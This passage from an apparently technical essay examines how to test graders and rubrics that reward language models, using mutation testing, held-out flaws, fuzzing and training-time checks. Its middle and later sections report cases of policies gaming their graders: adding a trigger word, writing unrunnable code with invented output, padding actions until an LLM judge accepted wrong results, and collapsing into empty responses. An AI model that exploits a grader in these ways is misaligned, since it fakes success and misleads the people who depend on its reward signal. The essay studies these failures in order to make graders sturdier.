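Mubric chose correctly between two responses about 63 percent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 52 percent with Gemini, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Both benchmarks are deliberately hard, so accuracy on ordinary pairs may be higher, but these results do not support using such a rubric alone to decide which of two similar responses is better.

Some of the other methods scored far below 50 percent, and one scored only 17 percent on the RM-Bench tasks with Gemini. A rubric that merely lacked information would score near 50 percent. Either these rubrics systematically favored the worse response, or many pairs tied and Yang and colleagues counted ties as errors. They do not explain how they treated ties, but ties seem likely, since the initial rubrics in all three of their examples gave full marks to both versions. The method with the lowest overall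 accuracy, TICK, uses checklists of yes-or-no questions, which produce few distinct scores.

If ties were counted as errors and a fifth of Mubric's pairs tied, it was right on 72 percent of the rest. A revision could then also raise accuracy without improving the rubric's judgment. If a new item separated tied pairs amounting to 8 percent of all pairs, and picked the better response only half the time, accuracy would rise by 4 points, about as much as the mutants added. The revision without mutants probably separated some ties too, and its accuracy fell, which is some evidence against this explanation. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show whether it is right.

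Even high accuracy on such pairs would not show that a rubric makes a good reward. The test compares finished responses that nobody wrote to satisfy the rubric, while a policy trained on the rubric may exploit a weakness that no benchmark pair involves.

### Why passing the retest is not enough

Mubric retests each revision on the mutated responses that prompted it. This can establish little. For example, three possible repairs to the tahini rubric all catch the planted claim about oil and still give the reference full marks.

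| New item | Planted claim about oil | Another false claim, such as that tahini must be boiled | Good recipe that uses untoasted seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does not claim that toasting removes the oils" | caught | missed | full marks |
| "Warns that burnt seeds taste bitter" | caught | missed | loses points |
| "Makes no false claims about tahini" | caught | caught, if the judge knows better | full marks |

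The first item is so narrow that it may never catch anything again. The second copies a detail of the reference and penalizes a good recipe that has no reason to mention it. Mubric's instruction to write general requirements makes such items less likely, but its retest cannot detect them. Detecting the first requires held-out flaws, which the revising model has not seen, and detecting the second requires harmless variants of good responses. Mubric's tests include none of these variants, so a revision that makes the rubric too strict can pass.

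Noise can also make a useless revision look successful. Suppose the judge penalizes each of three flaws in 30 percent of runs, and all three survive the first test. If the judge scores each once more, there is a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) that it will catch at least one, even if the revision had no effect. Rescoring with the old rubric alongside the new one would reveal this, because the old rubric would get the same extra chance to catch them.

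A further weakness is that one model, GPT-5.4, does all the auxiliary work in Mubric, including checking the flaws and revising the rubric. If it does not recognize that a mutated response is worse, that flaw is never used to revise the rubric. If it mistakes a harmless change for a flaw, it revises the rubric to penalize that change. Yang and colleagues do not report how often people agree with its checks.

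To hold out flaws, the experimenter divides them into two groups, revises the rubric with one group and computes the mutation score on the other. The choice of groups matters more than their size. Two false claims that one operator plants in the same recipe are so similar that a rubric item written for the first will probably catch the second, so it is safer to hold out whole operators. A rubric is specific to its task, so holding out whole tasks tests the procedure for writing and repairing rubrics rather than any single rubric. For verifiers of GPU kernels, Du and colleagues held out some of the faults within each problem, whereas *KernelMutate* (2026) holds out whole tasks.

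It also helps to use a different source of flaws for the final test. Canedo (2026) notes in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* that Terragni and colleagues improve tests with one mutation tool and validate them with another to avoid circularity. Forus, which handles insurance requests for specialty medicines, describes a simpler arrangement in *How we evaluate our LLM judge*. Its engineers plant errors in correct answers about patients, adjust the judge's instructions on one set and validate them on another. They also run the judge on the correct answers, and their main measure is how often it wrongly flags them. They admit that real mistakes are subtler than the ones their model plants. A held-out set from the same model cannot measure that difference.

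### Evidence that repairs carry over

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of whether repairs help with new faults. It examined almost 15 million mutants in 446,604 files at Google. Programmers changed more test code in files where they had seen mutants more often (a rank correlation of 0.9 between exposure and the average number of edits). A smaller share of the new mutants in those files survived (a correlation of −0.50). These new mutants are much like held-out flaws, because the system creates them when somebody changes the code again.

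Google's projects choose whether to use mutation testing, and the study could compare survival only among files that had mutants, so it can't rule out that survival would have fallen anyway as files accumulated tests. The correlation of 0.9 also describes averages, which hide differences between individual files. But the study found supporting evidence in 1,502 urgent bugs. In 70 percent of them, the faulty code had a surviving mutant that the tests written for the fix later killed. A programmer who had seen that mutant might have written a similar test before the bug caused trouble, though another test could have killed the mutant and missed the bug.

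Repairs to verifiers have also generalized in smaller studies. The inputs that Du and colleagues chose did only slightly worse on held-out faults than on the full set, and the count checks that Abrich added to two AppWorld tasks rejected none of 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) report that repaired verifiers were harder to fool, even for models stronger than those used in the repair.

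Programmers and language models can also learn the wrong lesson from a surviving mutant if they focus on that one example. Developers of test-writing tools increasingly give survivors to language models. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a coding agent receives the leading mutant that its test missed and is told to strengthen both the test and its bug fix. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89 percent on two benchmarks with this kind of feedback. A high score is less surprising when the tests were written with feedback from the mutants.

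Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs that would expose 1,154 faults missed by KernelBench's official inputs, and they varied the guidance it received. With only a warning that the tests might miss subtle bugs, the model's inputs exposed 42.9 percent of the faults. With a description of the families of fault and the safe range of inputs, they exposed 61.0 percent. With ten specific mutants, they exposed 57.3 percent, and Du and colleagues attribute the lower figure to overfitting. The gap is small, and the model had more attempts per problem when it worked from the descriptions, so this is weak evidence that descriptions are better than examples. It does suggest that examples add little once a model has been told what kind of fault to look for.

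A repair also has to use a standard that is independent of the work being checked. Canedo tested an air traffic control simulator in which waiting aircraft fly an oval pattern. One test checked that the pattern's width was within 6 percent of the expected value. A mutation that lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24 percent narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. Basing the expected width on published flight procedures instead let the tests catch 8 more of 46 mutants, although one person wrote both the simulator and its tests.

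Mubric's repair of the word-count rubric has a similar weakness. Like the consistency item discussed earlier, the revised item takes its standard from the response it grades, so it would accept an estimate calculated correctly from a speaking speed ten times too high.

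## What a mutation score says about training on the grader

A gap like the one in the repaired word-count rubric matters little if the rubric only grades finished responses, because few of them fall into it. It can matter much more during training, which reinforces whatever earns reward, including responses that fall into the gap by chance. This doesn't happen in software testing, where a gap in the tests matters only for faults already in the program.

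### Two graders with the same score

Suppose an experimenter plants 100 flaws, five each of 20 types, and two graders each catch 95. One grader is noisy and misses any flaw 5 percent of the time, at random, regardless of type. The other is incomplete and catches every flaw of 19 types but none of the twentieth. A response with any type of flaw earns 5 percent of the full reward on average from the noisy grader, while a response with the twentieth type always earns the full reward from the incomplete one.

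A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, the policy's wrong responses divide evenly among the 20 types, and training with the incomplete grader eventually eliminates every response that earns no reward and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

| Correct at the start | Wrong but always accepted at the start | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 83% |
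| 2% | 4.9% | 29% |

The average reward reaches its maximum in all three rows, so the training curve would look equally good in each. On the hardest task, 70% of the final responses are wrong and the grader accepts every one, although it would still catch 95 of the 100 planted flaws. With the noisy grader, correct responses would eventually dominate in every row because they receive 20 times as much reward as wrong ones.

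Real training can be more extreme. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It shows that among correct approaches that earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The mathematics depends only on the reward, so it should also apply to a wrong approach that the grader always accepts. If all the correct responses took one approach, accuracy would fall to zero in the last row, where the accepted flaw is more common than the correct response, and rise to 100 percent in the other two rows.

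Separate scores for each type distinguish the two graders, because the incomplete grader scores zero on one type. If five misses fell at random among the 100 flaws, the chance of all five being the same type would be about 1 in 3.8 million. Regrading the missed flaws would also distinguish the graders, because only the noisy one would catch any of them.

### Random errors mostly slow training

Rad and colleagues' theory covers graders like the noisy one, whose errors depend only on whether the response is correct. It predicts the direction of training from one number,

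$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts and FPR is the share of wrong ones. This equals the kill rate minus the false-reject rate, the difference used earlier to rank the verifiers in Yin and colleagues' study. If *p* is the share of wrong responses to a prompt, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

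where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong responses become rarer. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, they take over. By this rule, both verifiers in the earlier comparison (*J* = 0.54 and 0.23) would push a policy in the right direction if their errors were random.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with a test harness and then flipped the verdict with a fixed probability. They ran each condition five times for 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

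| False accepts | False rejects | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction every time. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise changes only the speed of learning, not the final result. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the runs with noise were still behind when training stopped.

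At the same *J* of 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. Rad and colleagues' equation for training as a whole fits this result better than the formula they connect it with, which covers the last stage of training and predicts the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false rejects. When 87 percent of responses are wrong, a grader that accepts 70 percent of them produces widely varying rewards (*σ* ≈ 0.44). One that rejects 70 percent of the correct responses and all the wrong ones gives almost everything zero (*σ* ≈ 0.19). The equation therefore predicts that training starts about 2.3 times as fast with the false rejects. This figure is rough because the theory describes very large groups of responses and the experiment used groups of eight.

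In most other experiments, training also tolerated random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a model trained with flipped verdicts on 40 percent of the questions scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. A different model in the same study collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

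If errors are random and their rates are known, the training program can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives a corrected reward that is right on average. With a false-accept rate *a*, a false-reject rate *b* and an original reward *r* of 0 or 1, such a correction takes the form

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

Planted flaws could provide the false acceptance rate, *a*, and harmless variants the false rejection rate, *b*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, an accepted response earns 1.12 and a rejected one −0.06, so the average reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. But the correction does not help with the incomplete grader, because a response with the twentieth flaw would earn 1.12 every time.

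### Systematic errors can stop or reverse learning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes controlled experiments with verifier errors that depend on the response. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, which an exact verifier can check. The researchers introduced one kind of error at a time into this verifier and trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, for 500 steps of 256 responses each. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20 percent correct and reached about 90 percent with the exact verifier.

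Random errors delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models soon stopped using that format. False accepts did more harm. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much as KernelBench's tolerance does. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything the models wrote, so the reward no longer separated good responses from bad ones and learning stalled.

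Another verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to otherwise sound solutions, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the exact verifier. The model had learned to write code it could not run and then make up the output.

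The researchers explain the difference by the trigger's conditional advantage. A trigger is the feature that makes the verifier accept, and its conditional advantage is the average amount by which responses with the trigger would outscore their group under an exact verifier. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how common it was at the start.

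| Trigger at the start | Responses with it are better than average | Responses with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | accuracy levels off too low | accuracy collapses |
| Rare | accuracy levels off too low | trigger dies out, little effect |

A mutation score doesn't reflect how often the policy's responses have a feature that the grader wrongly accepts, or how many of those responses are correct. An experimenter can estimate both before training by checking a few hundred responses from the untrained policy. A surviving flaw is most urgent to fix if the policy already makes it often.

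A grader can have a better mutation score and still train a worse policy. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the tolerant verifier accepted, leaving only the part above or below the correct answer. This one-sided verifier started with a lower false-accept rate than the full-range verifier. For example, if an experimenter planted 100 wrong totals, with 20 slightly too high and 20 slightly too low, the full-range verifier would accept 40 and score 60 percent, while the one-sided verifier would accept 20 and score 80 percent. Yet training with the one-sided verifier led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided error steadily pushes answers too high or too low.

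The verifiers in these experiments had artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi report similar outcomes with real graders. In one study, a policy trained on an LLM judge's verdicts collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty responses and within about 170 steps. Testing the judge on an empty response would have exposed the flaw, but an experimenter who makes small edits to a good response would probably not think of deleting all of it.

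Some false accepts do little damage. In another study from the survey, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The duplicate writes that Abrich found in AppWorld earn the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither correct nor encourage them.

### Searching for accepted wrong answers

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs, many of them malformed, and looking for failures. Fuzzing a grader means searching for any wrong response that the grader accepts, whether or not it resembles a good one. The search can also use each verdict to guide later attempts, as training does.

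*Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes verifiers of arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The first round resembles mutation testing because it builds wrong responses from the known answer using fixed categories of error, such as a contradictory final answer or a wrong argument. A stricter version of each verifier decides which acceptances are errors. The deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Since the author wrote the faults, these rates do not show how often real verifiers err.

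The search then kept the wrong responses that had passed and altered them further. After one round, every case in all three families was a wrong response that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected. A search that tried responses from a fixed pool found an accepted wrong answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls.

The study also ran a small simulation of training, in which a program chose among fixed response templates and adjusted its choices according to the reward. On arithmetic, the average reward from the faulty verifier reached 0.97 while only 17 percent of responses were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and accuracy both reached 0.91. No language model was trained, so the result shows how feedback shifts choices toward responses that exploit a gap in the verifier, but not how quickly a real policy would find one.

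A mutation score lets an experimenter compare graders, or versions of one grader, on the same flaws. The 100 percent from the adaptive fuzzing search shows that the verifier has a gap and that feedback leads to it quickly, which is closer to the danger in training. It is not an error rate, because the search kept only its successes. Fuzzing needs a reliable way to recognize wrong answers. In the study, an open-source arithmetic checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of one kind, but those 10 counted as wrong only under the study's stricter rule for marking a final answer.

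Fuzzing, like mutation testing, can't distinguish a working grader from one that accepts nothing unless it also tests good responses. An open-source validator of tool calls got a perfect score by accepting none of the 80 wrong calls it was tested on. But it couldn't read any of them, and the test set had no correct calls to show whether it accepted anything.

Training can expose gaps in a grader that a prepared list of mutations misses. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing simulated environments, describes a verifier used as the reward in reinforcement learning. An agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated text until the LLM judge inside the verifier accepted wrong results. Adding a general check on style stopped this in later experiments. The paper also describes tests of the verifier that change the reference actions in ways that should or should not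 affect the verdict. A list of small changes to correct actions is unlikely to include the kind of text the agent learned to write.

### Mutation testing as an admission check

Developers can also use mutation to decide which tasks are fit for training. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its program joins short tasks into long workflows, such as looking up a figure in one application and using it in another. It runs each workflow once to record the correct value at every step. It then changes one intermediate value at a time, such as by moving a date by a week or leaving out a fee, and runs the rest of the workflow with the error in place.

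A change counts as caught if a check on a later step fails, if the final verifier fails, or if the outputs or stored data differ from those of the correct run. Hu and colleagues keep a workflow if at least half of its changes are caught. In one round, they ran 17,857 changes on 417 candidate workflows and kept 327 of the workflows.

| Outcome of the planted change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
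| Caught by a verifier | 5,534 | 31% |
| Caught only by comparison with the correct run | 6,394 | 36% |
| Not caught | 5,929 | 33% |

By definition, the uncaught changes in the last row left the outputs and stored data as they were in the correct run, so many of them were probably harmless, like the omitted form fields in WorkArena whose defaults were already right. The middle row is more worrying because those errors changed the result and no verifier detected them. If all the uncaught changes were harmless, the verifiers caught 46 percent of the real errors (5,534 of 11,928).

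The admission test uses a comparison with the correct run in place of the benchmark's judge, a language model that checks an agent's results against a rubric. This effectively amounts to assuming that the judge never makes a mistake, and a task can pass mainly because of that assumption.

The test exposed a serious weakness in the original verifiers. Of the 135 final verifiers for the short tasks, 76 referred only to values computed during the run they were checking, so a run with consistent but wrong values could pass, just as a consistent estimate passes the word-count rubric. Hu and colleagues repaired this by setting the expected values to those of the correct run. Without this repair and the final comparison, the median workflow caught none of its changes, and only 3 of the 417 would have passed the test.

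The threshold guarantees that at least half of the planted errors in an admitted workflow have some effect that an ideal check could detect, but not that the verifier detects any particular kind. A workflow with 43 planted errors, about the average, passes if 22 are caught, even if the other 21 include every wrong date. Raising the threshold to 95 percent could leave the same problem, as the incomplete grader shows. Requiring a minimum score for each type of error would be safer.

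Hu and colleagues used the admitted tasks for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates selected examples. A false accept adds a bad example to the training set. In reinforcement learning, the policy would receive the reward each time it repeated the error, so a threshold that is adequate for choosing examples may be too low for choosing reward tasks.

### What a clean result can rule out

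Suppose a grader catches every planted flaw. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, give the standard bound for this case. If none of *M* independently drawn mutants survives, then with 95 percent confidence the chance that another one drawn in the same way would survive is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/M}.$$

If a grader catches every mutant, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 26 percent for 10 mutants and 3 percent for 100. This bound applies only to flaws from the same source as the mutants, and a policy's responses come from a different source that changes with every update.

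Training also produces far more responses than anyone could plant. Each run in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* generated 128,000. If one in 10,000 responses is wrong in a particular way, 99 percent of samples of 100 would contain no example of it, but a run of 128,000 would produce about 13. If the grader accepts these responses, training can reinforce them, although the experiments with rare triggers suggest that many such responses disappear.

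A score from before training can therefore prove that a grader has a gap, because one harmful flaw that the grader reliably misses is enough, but no score can prove that no gaps remain. A low score is a good reason to repair or reject a grader, while a high score justifies starting training only if further checks are made along the way.

### Repeating the score during training

One way to address these limits is to report scores by flaw type and recompute them as the policy changes. Recomputing them would help even if the policy never exploited the grader, because a grader's accuracy depends on which model's responses it grades. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. An early score would overstate how well such a verifier catches the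 errors of an improved policy. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much early tests understate the exploitable errors.

The repeated test should plant flaws in the policy's current responses as well as in the original reference. In the experiment with "Certainly", an exact verifier that also accepts anything containing the word would reject every wrong answer planted in a reference without it. Once the policy opens every response with the word, the verifier accepts every flaw planted in those responses, and the score falls from 100 percent to zero. The experimenter can tell from the drop that something is wrong without knowing about the word. The method is less useful for a gap such as the false speaking speed, because the word-count rubric would still catch arithmetic errors planted in a response that uses the wrong speed.

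Mohsin and colleagues use mutation throughout training to teach an agent to write better tests, rather than to monitor a fixed grader. The agent repairs a bug and writes a test for the repair. A program then alters the repair to introduce faults, and an independent set of tests filters out any variant that is still correct. Part of the agent's reward is the share of the remaining variants that its test detects.

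This makes the mutation score a target, and the policy could learn to detect only the kinds of faults that the program plants. Mohsin and colleagues limit the risk by giving a correct repair more weight than the rest of the reward combined, and by deducting points when the test's verdict is wrong. They evaluated the agent's tests on a fixed collection that included incorrect repairs written by several models. Training raised the share of incorrect repairs that the tests rejected from 73.0 to 87.4 percent, and the tests also accepted more of the correct ones. Rewarding only correct repairs produced about a third of the gain. The collection came from the benchmark's own issues and tests, so the results don't show how the agent's tests would handle other kinds of mistakes.

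Repeated mutation scores and scores by type both miss a flaw that nobody has listed and that leaves the grader's other checks intact. Finding such a flaw requires comparing the grader's verdicts with a more reliable judgment on a sample of the policy's responses. If the reward rises but the more reliable judgment shows no improvement, the grader may have such a flaw even when every mutation score is high.

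If the more reliable grader is practical to run during training, it can also supply some of the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the exact verifier once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. The case that collapsed recovered only when the exact verifier graded every second step. In most runs the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so the faulty verifier still accepted nearly every wrong response by the end.
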